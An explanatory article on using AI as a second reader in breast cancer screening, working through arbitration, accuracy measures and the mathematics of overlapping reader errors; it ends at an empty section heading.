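# What human second readers add to AI reading of medical images when their errors overlap

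## Double reading and the places an AI reader can take in it

Breast screening programmes look for early cancers by X-raying the breasts of women who have no symptoms. In most of Europe, two trained people judge each woman's images, which is called double reading. In the United States, one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Double reading takes a lot of time from skilled readers, who are scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. Neural network software can now read the same images, and services are testing it in place of one of the two people or alongside both.

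### One mammogram through an English service

When a 58-year-old woman attends her three-yearly screen in the NHS Breast Screening Programme, a mammographer takes two views of each breast. The first reader compares the images with her earlier mammograms and records them as normal, or as abnormal with a reason for recall. A second reader then does the same. The programme requires both reads and expects every reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year.

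If both readers pass the images as normal, she gets a letter and another invitation in three years. If they disagree, a third experienced reader or a small panel reviews the images and decides, a step called arbitration. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, usually to bring down a high recall rate. This choice affects workload. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five services. The three that arbitrated only disagreements sent 2.7% to 3.9% of women to arbitration, and the two that arbitrated every recall sent 5.6% and 12.1%.

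Recall means an appointment at an assessment clinic for more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. The last step is slow because the service has to wait to see which of the women it sent home develop cancer before their next screen is due. These are called interval cancers, and readers review the earlier images to learn from them.

Arbitrators see only the cases that the readers pass on to them. According to the NHS guidance, an arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading" and can only cut unnecessary recalls. A cancer that both readers call normal usually doesn't reach arbitration, so it matters a great deal whether the two readers miss the same cases.

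### The accuracy measures on 10,000 women

The figures in this example are invented but close to real ones. A service screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have a cancer that is found either at screening or before the next screen. Two readers each want to recall 400 women, 45 of them with cancer, but their lists differ. Both lists include the same 39 women with cancer, each includes 6 that the other lacks, and 9 are on neither. The readers disagree about 350 women, 12 with cancer and 338 without. The arbiters recall 9 of the 12 and 66 of the 338. Including the women both readers wanted to recall, the service recalls 300 women, 48 of whom have cancer.

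| Measure | Meaning | First reader alone | Two readers with arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer who get a recall | 45/60 = 75% | 48/60 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who get the all-clear | 9,585/9,940 = 96.4% | 9,688/9,940 = 97.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 45/400 = 11% | 48/300 = 16% |
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women who get a recall | 4.0% | 3.0% |
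| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers surfacing before the next screen, per 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The fall in recalls is realistic. Among 315,395 English women who had attended screening before, first readers recalled 3.90% and second readers 3.61%, but only 3.01% were recalled after arbitration, according to *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and found a sensitivity of 75% for single reading and 83% for double reading. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and all three studies date from the film era.

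Sensitivity also depends on which cancers a study counts. Suppose another 40 of the 10,000 women have a cancer that is found only at the next screening round. If the study also counts those as misses, the same 48 detections give a sensitivity of 48%. This is why Warren and colleagues, who followed women for 39 months, report a sensitivity of 48.0% for ordinary human double reading. Kelly and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91% for their AI system when they count only cancers found at screening and 54% when they add the later ones.

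The narrower count also favours human readers over AI. If "cancer" means only a cancer that the human readers found at the time, their sensitivity starts at or near 100%, and an AI gets no credit for finding one they missed. Six of the thirteen studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) had no interval-cancer follow-up.

### Blinded and unblinded second reading

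A blinded second reader gives an opinion without knowing the first reader's. English screening software offers blinding as an option, although paper notes sometimes reveal the first opinion. Only one of the five services in Kelly and colleagues' study used blinding.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second reading across 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman, a blinded second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time and an unblinded one 33.0%. When the first reader had passed her as normal, knowing this made practically no difference. At a first screen, the second reader recalled about 2.3% either way. So seeing the first reader's opinion seems to make second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not with a normal result. Where a service arbitrates only disagreements,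 those extra agreed recalls skip arbitration. Centres chose their own practice, so some of the gap may have other causes. For example, first readers at blinded centres also recalled slightly fewer women, even though first readers had no earlier opinion to see.

An AI that works from the images alone is always blinded to the human reader's findings. The design of the service determines whether the human reader sees the AI's marks, and a reader who has seen them gives a different kind of second opinion from one who has not.

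### From image to score to opinion

Google's system, which Warren and colleagues tested, works in three steps. One network takes all four images and estimates how likely cancer is for the case as a whole. Another looks for lesions in each view and draws boxes around them. A third combines their output and scores every box. The highest box score becomes the score for the case:

$$s = \max(b_1, \dots, b_n)$$

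The system's opinion is "recall" if the score $s$ is at least the operating point $t$, and "normal" otherwise. Arbiters in the study saw the boxes that met the operating point but not their scores, so a case that barely met it could look the same to them as one that far exceeded it.

Scales differ between products. Transpara, which Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2023) used on three-dimensional mammograms in *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, scores each examination from 0 to 9.99. A score ranks women by suspicion but is not necessarily a probability of cancer, and someone still has to choose a threshold.

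Small changes in the AI's operating point have large effects. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) simulated replacing one of two readers with an AI on 257,671 Danish examinations. According to figures given by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI and the remaining reader found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% with the operating point at about 9.57. At 9.71, they found 5.13 and recalled 2.71%. A shift of 0.14 on a ten-point scale therefore led to roughly 100 fewer cancers found and about 1,700 fewer recalls.

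A threshold that suits one year's images may not suit another's. Kelly and colleagues set theirs on data from around 2016, then ran the system without affecting care at two London services in 2023 and 2024. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray machines seem to have contributed to the problem. Any figure for "the AI" therefore applies to one version of the software at one threshold, on images from particular machines.

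### Where the AI can sit

**Replacing one reader.** One person reads, the AI gives the other opinion, and people arbitrate when the two differ. This halves the human reads before arbitration, except in cases the software cannot handle. In Warren and colleagues' study, it could not handle 8.7% of women, for reasons such as breast implants or a non-standard number of images. More cases also go to arbitration, which rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of women at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Some simulations drop arbitration and recall anyone whom either reader flags. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes another variant, in which the AI's opinion counts only if it agrees with the first person's, and a second person reads the cases where they disagree.

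An AI can be added as a **third reader** while both human readers stay. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one arm of ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result. Every examination above the AI's operating point went to their consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Unlike a human arbiter in the usual pathway, this AI can send a case to consensus that both radiologists have cleared. This arrangement saves no first or second reads, and it adds to the consensus meeting's workload.

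**Sorting cases into one or two human reads.** In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the AI placed each examination in one of ten risk bands. One radiologist read each examination in bands 1 to 9 and two read each one in band 10, with the AI's marks visible from band 8 upwards. Il Sole 24 Ore reports in *Oncological prevention* that Italy has a similar new national recommendation, under which two radiologists need not read every screening mammogram.

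**Deciding some cases alone.** When the AI clears a woman by itself, human readers contribute nothing to that decision. In a Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues describe, the AI cleared women who scored under 5, automatically recalled those who scored above 9.989 and left the rest to two readers. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a more cautious version. Their AI cleared only the cases it was confident were normal and sent the others to a radiologist without showing its opinion, except for a safety-net warning on those it was confident were suspicious.

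Services can also combine these designs. The GEMINI evaluation in Scotland tested seventeen scenarios on nearly 11,000 mammograms, and the best of them replaced one reader while keeping the AI as an extra safeguard, according to Labmate Online's *AI boosts breast cancer detection by over 10%, study shows*. In another design, the AI only marks the image and gives no decision of its own, so it affects the result only through the person looking at the marks.

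### Replacing a person and adding one

Most studies of these arrangements compare an AI-supported service with the human-only service it would replace, to find out what is lost or gained when the AI takes over some of the reading. That comparison is useful to a health service short of radiologists, but it doesn't show what the remaining human reader contributes once an AI reads every image.

With $D$ for the number of cancers found, the two comparisons are:

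$$\text{effect of replacement} = D(\text{human + AI}) - D(\text{human + human})$$

$$\text{added value of the human reader} = D(\text{human + AI}) - D(\text{AI alone})$$

The same subtraction applies to false recalls and reading hours. A full account of what a human second reader adds includes both, along with the extra cancers found, because the reader may find few extra cancers and still spare many healthy women a trip to the clinic.

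In the earlier example of 10,000 women, two human readers find 48 with cancer. If an AI replaces the second reader and the new pair also finds 48, the study will show no drop in the number of cancers found. The remaining human adds 8 detections if the AI alone would have found 40, but only one if it would have found 47, and that one requires 10,000 human reads and the arbitration that follows. The replacement study gives the same result in both cases, however precise it is, so distinguishing them requires a result for the AI alone.

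In Sossavi and colleagues' table of ScreenTrustCAD results, two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.93%, while one radiologist with the AI found 4.70 and recalled 2.80%. Per 10,000 women, replacing one radiologist with the AI finds 2 more cancers and recalls 13 fewer women. The AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 and recalled 1.55%. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore finds about 3 more cancers per 10,000 women but recalls 125 more women, which is a much less favorable trade-off. Sossavi and colleagues do not state whether radiologists had already dismissed some of the AI's recalls at a consensus meeting. If they had, the "AI alone" result includes human work, and the comparison understates what people contribute.

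Human review can also lower cancer detection while preventing many false recalls. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, 80 of whom had cancers that came to light only after that screen. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall.

Few studies that pair an AI with a human reader also report how the AI performs alone. Sossavi and colleagues count four among their thirteen studies, though five may be nearer, since Elhakim and colleagues also report stand-alone accuracy. Sossavi and colleagues left the AI-alone results out of their pooled analysis because they had "no direct clinical analogue". That is fair for advising services that will keep human readers, but it leaves out the baseline needed to measure what those readers add. Many other studies test an AI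 only by itself, but borrowing a baseline from one of them would mix different women, follow-up periods and software versions.

Even within one study, an AI that reads with a human partner and has arbitration behind it can use a different threshold from one that decides alone. Dahlblom and colleagues used 8.74 for the first role and 7.57 for the second. Testing the AI alone at the threshold chosen for a pair could make it look worse than it needs to, and so make the human reader look more useful.

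A few experiments are designed to test what human second readers add to AI reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read first and nine human readers read second. The experiment varied whether the readers knew that the first opinion came from a machine. The proportion of cancers among its 220 cases was far higher than in routine screening, so its results do not translate directly into cancers detected or recalls per 1,000 women screened.

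## How overlapping errors limit what a second reader can add

A human reader can add a cancer detection only where the AI has missed one. Two readers who each find most cancers can still add little to each other if they tend to miss the same ones. The two miss rates and the correlation between the readers' errors determine what share of cancers both miss.

### The chance that both readers miss a cancer

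Pick a woman at random from those in a screening service who have cancer. Let $X_1$ equal 1 if the AI misses her cancer and 0 if it finds it, and let $X_2$ record the same for the human reader. The average of $X_1$ over all such women is the AI's miss rate $m_1$, and the average of $X_2$ is the human's, $m_2$. The product $X_1X_2$ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance of a shared miss. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

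$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[X_1X_2] = m_1m_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)$$

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the same expression for two computer programs that fail on the same input. They review the practice of running several versions of a program side by side to guard against faults, and much of the theory about pairs of readers comes from that field.

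Covariance equals correlation times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability $m$ and otherwise 0 has variance $m - m^2$, or $m(1-m)$. So, with $\rho$ for the correlation between the misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose the AI misses 20% of cancers and the human misses 25%. (The figures in this running example are invented.) If their errors are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of cancers, and the human can catch the other 15% that the AI misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the share that both miss rises by 0.4 × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.9 percentage points, to 11.9%. The human can then catch only 8.1%, even though each reader's own miss rate is unchanged.

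| Correlation of misses | Both miss | Only the human finds | Only the AI finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 11.5% | 16.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 66.9% |
| 0.6 | 15.4% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 70.4% |
| 0.87 (the maximum) | 20.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The correlation cannot reach 1 here because the human misses more cancers than the AI does, so the AI must catch some of the cancers the human misses. It cannot fall below −0.29, the value when the human and the AI never miss the same cancer.

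A correlation between two readers' errors is hard to interpret without their miss rates. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) works through a hypothetical audit in which a doctor is wrong on 9.5% of cases and a language model on 7.5%. Both are wrong on 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. The running example has a similar ratio, 2.4, at a correlation of 0.4, but the correlation in the audit is only 0.10 because errors are rarer there.

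The formula is an identity, so it holds for any pair of readers, whatever causes their errors. But the numbers that go into it describe only one population of women, one operating point, and opinions that the two readers formed separately. Lowering the AI's threshold changes the correlation as well as the miss rate. A service has to estimate the correlation from paired readings.

### What arbitration has to keep

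The 8.1% is an upper limit on what the human can add, because a cancer counts as found if either reader finds it. Littlewood and colleagues call this a 1-out-of-2 system with perfect adjudication. Their standard example is a nuclear plant with two separate safety channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. In screening, the same rule would mean recalling every healthy woman whom either reader flagged. Arbitration prevents that but also discards some real cancers.

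Let $H$ be the share of cancers that only the human finds and $A$ the share that only the AI finds. Suppose arbitration keeps a fraction $a$ of the first and $b$ of the second, and that cancers both readers flag go straight to recall. Then:

$$\text{sensitivity of the pair} = P(\text{both find}) + aH + bA$$

$$\text{sensitivity of the AI alone} = P(\text{both find}) + A$$

The pair does better only if $aH > (1-b)A$, that is, if the rescued cancers that survive arbitration outnumber the AI's detections that people throw away. Rearranged, the condition is:

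$$b > 1 - a\,\frac{H}{A}$$

At a correlation of 0.4, $H$ is 8.1% and $A$ is 13.1%. If arbitration keeps 70% of the human-only detections, it must keep more than about 57% of the AI-only detections for the pair to beat the AI alone. With independent errors, the break-even point would be 47.5%. Overlap raises the break-even point because it removes the same number of cancers from both groups, which shrinks the smaller human-only group by a larger proportion.

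A human reader adds little even when arbitration goes fairly well. If arbitration keeps 70% of both the AI-only and the human-only detections, the pair finds 81.7% of cancers, compared with 80% for the AI alone. If it instead keeps only half of the AI-only detections, the pair finds 79.1%, slightly fewer than the AI alone. Reader experiments and trials give some idea of how often people overrule correct AI findings.

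Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, help explain why arbitration might dismiss real cancers. They studied an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader, and they distinguished between overlooking a lesion and seeing it but judging it harmless. The software's mark can correct an oversight, but the reader must still judge what the lesion is. An arbiter faces the same difficulty when only the AI has flagged a lesion, and one subtle enough for a trained reader to miss may well look harmless to the next.

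### False recalls and the human veto

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms among women without cancer, though with a separate correlation. Suppose the AI flags 6% of healthy women and the human 4%, with a correlation of 0.2 between their false alarms. The two would flag the same 1.2% of healthy women, compared with 0.24% if their false alarms were independent. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the AI alone would wrongly recall 596. The human would also flag about 116 of these women and clear the other 480. The human would flag another 281 healthy women whom the AI clears.

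If arbitration keeps 20% of the false alarms and 70% of the cancers that only one reader flagged, the pair wrongly recalls about 268 women and finds 49 cancers. Compared with the AI alone, that is 328 fewer false recalls and one more cancer found. In this example, nearly all of the benefit of adding a human reader goes to women without cancer.

A human can therefore be useful without finding any cancers the AI missed. In a hypothetical arrangement that requires less reading, a person looks only at the images the AI has flagged and can cancel a recall but never start one. If the person cancels 80% of the AI-only false alarms and, by mistake, 30% of the AI-only cancers, false recalls fall from 596 to 212 and cancers found fall from 48 to between 45 and 46. That is about 160 fewer false recalls for each additional cancer missed. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the service weighs the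 two harms. Raising the AI's operating threshold also reduces false recalls and misses more cancers, but it needs no reader. The human veto is therefore worthwhile only if it avoids more false recalls per cancer missed than raising the threshold does.

Shared misses greatly reduce what a second reader can add by rescuing cancers the AI missed, but they do no harm when the second reader's role is to veto the AI's recalls. If every recall needs both readers' agreement, the service keeps only the cancers that both find, and that number, shown in the last column of the table, rises with the correlation between their misses. This strict veto would lose 12 of the AI's 48 cancers if misses were independent, about 8 at a correlation of 0.4, and 3 at the maximum correlation. The best partner for an AI therefore depends on what the service wants the partner to do. An ideal vetoer finds the same cancers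 as the AI and raises different false alarms, while an ideal rescuer finds different cancers.

### Why readers fail together without any contact

It is tempting to assume that readers who never confer will err independently. Software engineers once made that assumption about programs by separate teams, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why it fails. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to the same specification. For each input $x$, some proportion $\theta(x)$ of these programs would fail. Two programs drawn separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so on any one input their failures are independent. Averaging over inputs gives:

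$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

When some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though nobody copied anything. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two identical coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

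Cancers vary far more than those coins. Suppose a quarter of them are hard to see, and that the AI misses 65% of these and the human 70%. Among the easier three-quarters, the AI misses 5% and the human 10%. The overall miss rates are again 20% and 25%. Within each group the readers err independently, but across all cancers they both miss 11.75%, which gives a correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain almost all of the overlap in the running example. The cancers the AI misses are more likely to be hard ones, so the human misses 59% of them too.

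The correlation depends on the mix of cases as much as on the readers. If only a tenth of the cancers were hard, the same two readers would show a correlation of 0.28. In a test set of only hard cancers, the correlation would be zero, even though both would miss 45.5% of them. This illustrates why Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of joint failure varies from input to input.

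Both readers in that calculation found the same cancers hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that condition. If programmers use different methods, each method can have its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

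The covariance between the two readers' misses can be negative. Suppose the AI and the human each find a quarter of cancers hard, and the two quarters do not overlap. Each reader's overall miss rate stays the same, but only 2.75% of cancers are now missed by both, fewer than if their misses were independent. This is the best theoretical argument for pairing a person with a machine, since the two may well find different cancers hard.

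The theory does not show that errors in real systems are negatively correlated. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could justify assuming this, and that engineers had to measure the dependence. Littlewood and Miller had calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative result came from a rather contrived experiment in which the researchers had planted the errors.

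A less accurate human can also add more than a better one if their errors overlap less with the AI's. A human who misses 35% of cancers, with no correlation to the AI's misses, leaves 7% of cancers undetected by either. The better human in the running example, whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the AI's, leaves 11.9%. Arbitration reduces this advantage because the weaker reader disputes more of the AI's correct findings. For the weaker reader and the AI to beat the AI alone, arbitration would have to keep more than 67.5% of the AI-only detections, compared with 57% for the better reader.

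Neither model fits image reading exactly. Both give averages over readers drawn at random, whereas a service has particular radiologists and one version of one AI product. They also assume that, on any given case, the two readers' errors are independent. This may not hold for two radiologists who trained together or who read the same misleading note in a woman's file.

### The experiment with 27 programs

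Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed its own 200-case acceptance test, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

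Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, and more than one remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been corrected through earlier use. Their preliminary analysis found that every common fault appeared at both universities, so attending the same university does not explain the overlap. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the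 programmers' working environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. One California program failed on 97 cases, and one Virginia program also failed on 94 of them. Another California program failed on 260 cases, and none of the nine Virginia programs failed on any of those. The average correlation would have been little help in choosing a partner for either program, and it would be equally little help to a service choosing an AI to work with its own radiologists.

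According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three of the programs were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some trios did worse than some individual programs. Advocates of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. The experiment covered one small application and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. For image reading, it is a counterexample to the idea that separate work guarantees separate errors, but it does not estimate how much the errors of a radiologist and an AI overlap.

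### How many independent readers a panel is worth

If two correlated readers are worth less than two independent ones, it is natural to ask how many they are worth. Suppose $n$ equally accurate readers each give a numerical estimate, such as a suspicion score, and a service averages them. Each estimate has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two readers have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is:

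$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]}{n}$$

An average of $k$ independent readers has error variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of readers:

$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of $\rho = 0.4$, two readers are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones, five to 1.92 and ten to 2.17. As $n$ grows, the equivalent number of independent readers, $k$, approaches $1/\rho$, so a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent readers at this correlation.

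Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of equivalence for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that positive dependence can make the value of each additional source fall very quickly. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, but notes that agreement among experts varies widely between fields.

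Screening does not meet most of this formula's assumptions. Readers usually give a yes or a no, and the service combines these answers by rule and by discussion instead of averaging scores. The formula's $\rho$ measures the correlation between errors in scores, which may differ from the correlation between misses. In a panel that mixes people and software, the correlation is unlikely to be the same for every pair. The effective number is best read as a warning about diminishing returns, and it cannot predict how many cancers a third reader would find.

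How the service combines opinions can matter more than the number of readers. In the earlier example, each human reader misses 70% of the hard quarter of cancers and 10% of the rest. If any one reader can trigger a recall, five together miss only 4.2% of cancers, but their false alarms also add up. Under a majority vote, one reader misses 25%, three miss 21.7% and five miss 21.6%, but with larger panels the figure rises back towards 25%. Most readers miss the hard cancers, so adding readers makes the majority more likely to miss them too. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their software examples, where seven versions did better than any larger number.

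If a third reader settles disagreements between two others without regard to their opinions, the result is a majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues point out that diversity among readers can make such a vote less accurate. For example, three separate groups of cancers might each make up 5% of the total. The first reader misses groups one and two, the second misses two and three, and the third misses one and three. Each reader misses 10% of cancers and any two readers miss only 5% in common, but the vote misses all 15%, whereas three identical readers would miss only 10%. Low overlap between the first two readers therefore does not guarantee a good result after arbitration, which also depends on which errors the arbiter makes.

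### When one reader sees the other's opinion

All of these models have the readers judge separately. Many services let the human see the AI's marks, and the human's errors then depend on what the AI did. Strigini and colleagues handle this by splitting the human's miss rate in two:

$$P(\text{human misses}) = P(\text{human misses} \mid \text{AI finds})(1-m_1) + P(\text{human misses} \mid \text{AI misses})\,m_1$$

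In the running example, a human who reads without seeing the AI's marks misses 16% of the cancers that the AI finds and 60% of those it misses, for an overall miss rate of 25%. Suppose the reader now sees the marks and makes the final decision. The marks help, so the reader misses only 10% of the cancers the AI finds, but unmarked images are reassuring, so the reader misses 70% of those the AI misses. The overall miss rate falls to 22%. A study that compared readers with and without the software would correctly report an improvement. However, the AI alone misses only 20%, because the 8% of all cancers that the AI finds and the reader dismisses outnumber the 6% that the AI misses and the reader catches.

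The two effects in that example are opposite, so an overall average can hide the harmful one. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, developed a method for separating them. They applied it to 50 readers who had each interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer marks. They warned that common ways of assessing such aids may miss cases where the aid makes decisions worse.

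The human's opinion can also influence the software if the software has access to it. Amoei and colleagues describe a later analysis of 58 cases sampled from a trial of doctors working with a language model. The model's answer included every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. An AI that sees only the images cannot defer to a radiologist in this way, so in most screening designs the risk is that the human defers to the AI. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. A correlation measured from separate readings can then still apply to the first two opinions, although whoever settles a disagreement will usually have seen both.

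## Measuring disagreement and shared errors

A screening service that collects two opinions on every woman can count its readers' disagreements the same day. Counting the cancers that both readers missed can take years, because the service must first learn which women had cancer. Most studies of agreement between screening readers measure only the disagreements, according to *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, although how many more cancers a human second reader can find depends on the errors the two readers share.

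### One table, split by who had cancer

The same article gives both counts for 315,395 English women who had attended screening before. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and each reported that they had not seen the other's opinion. A woman counts as having cancer if doctors found it at that screen, before the next one, or at the next one about three years later.

| Opinions | All women | With cancer | Without cancer |
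|---|---|---|---|
| Both recall | 7,488 | 2,564 | 4,924 |
| Only the first reader recalls | 4,820 | 211 | 4,609 |
| Only the second reader recalls | 3,900 | 338 | 3,562 |
| Neither recalls | 299,187 | 2,464 | 296,723 |
| Total | 315,395 | 5,577 | 309,818 |

(The article prints 4,492 for the healthy women whom both readers recalled, which is the figure from its table for first-time attenders. The row and column totals require 4,924.)

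At the time of reading, a service can see only the "all women" column. The other two columns show which decisions were errors, because they separate the women with cancer, who should have been recalled, from those without it. The readers disagreed about 549 women with cancer, but they both passed another 2,464 women with cancer as normal.

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of how far classifiers err on different cases. Several of these measures use only four counts: the women both readers got right ($N_{11}$), those only the first reader got right ($N_{10}$), those only the second got right ($N_{01}$), and those both got wrong ($N_{00}$). Let $N$ be the total number of women, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares that the first and second reader got wrong. The measures are then defined as follows.

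| Measure | Formula | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discordance | $(N_{10}+N_{01})/N$ | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| Shared-error rate | $N_{00}/N$ | 44.2% | 1.6% |
| Shared-error rate if errors were independent | $m_1m_2$ | 24.1% | 0.08% |
| McNemar's statistic | $(N_{10}-N_{01})^2/(N_{10}+N_{01})$ | 29.4 | 134.2 |
| Error correlation | $\dfrac{N_{00}/N - m_1m_2}{\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}}$ | 0.80 | 0.53 |
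| Q statistic | $\dfrac{N_{11}N_{00}-N_{10}N_{01}}{N_{11}N_{00}+N_{10}N_{01}}$ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_{obs}-p_{exp})/(1-p_{exp})$ | 0.80 | 0.53 |

If the readers' misses had been independent, both readers would have missed about 1,344 of the cancers. The actual number was 2,464. Some of these cancers were probably too small for any reader to see at the time.

**McNemar's test** checks whether one reader errs more often than the other by comparing the 338 cancers that only the second reader recalled with the 211 that only the first recalled. The resulting statistic is 29.4. If both readers had the same miss rate, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence that second readers missed fewer cancers. But the formula does not include the shared misses, $N_{00}$, so the statistic would be 29.4 whether there were 2,464 of them or none. If the test shows no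 difference, the readers have similar error rates but may still miss cancers in quite different women.

The **error correlation** is the $\rho$ in the previous section's formula for shared misses. The **Q statistic** depends only on the odds ratio, $N_{11}N_{00}/N_{10}N_{01}$. The odds that the second reader missed a cancer were about 89 times as high if the first reader had missed it, and the odds ratio for false recalls was also about 89. Q is therefore the same for women with cancer and healthy women, but the correlation is lower among healthy women, for whom errors are much rarer. Q is less useful for comparing pairs of readers whose errors overlap heavily, because their Q values are all just below 1.

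**Cohen's kappa** compares the observed agreement $p_{obs}$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_{exp}$. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether two observers were right or wrong instead of to the answers they gave, and called the result error consistency. For observers who are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is:

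$$p_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

When all the women have cancer, or all are healthy, two readers who give the same opinion are either both right or both wrong, so error consistency equals ordinary kappa. For all the women together, error consistency is 0.61, but this figure combines two very different errors, missed cancers and false recalls. Two-thirds of the shared errors are false recalls.

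*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets these values using a model in which one reader copies the other's answer with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the probability of copying. The English readers' misses therefore overlapped about as much as if one had copied the other on 80% of the cancers. They worked separately, however, and the difficulty of the cases probably explains most of the overlap. The copying interpretation fails when the readers differ in accuracy. For example, if one reader never errs, error consistency is zero whatever the other's accuracy.

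None of these measures reliably predicts how well a team will do. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three simple classifiers that sorted cell samples from breast lumps into benign and malignant. No measure had a correlation above 0.47 with a team's gain over its best member, though those gains were small. In their other experiments, the shared-error rate was among the measures most closely related to the accuracy of a majority vote. The four counts are more useful to a screening service than any index, because the service can use them to work out the effect of its own arbitration rule.

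### Why kappa misleads when disease is rare

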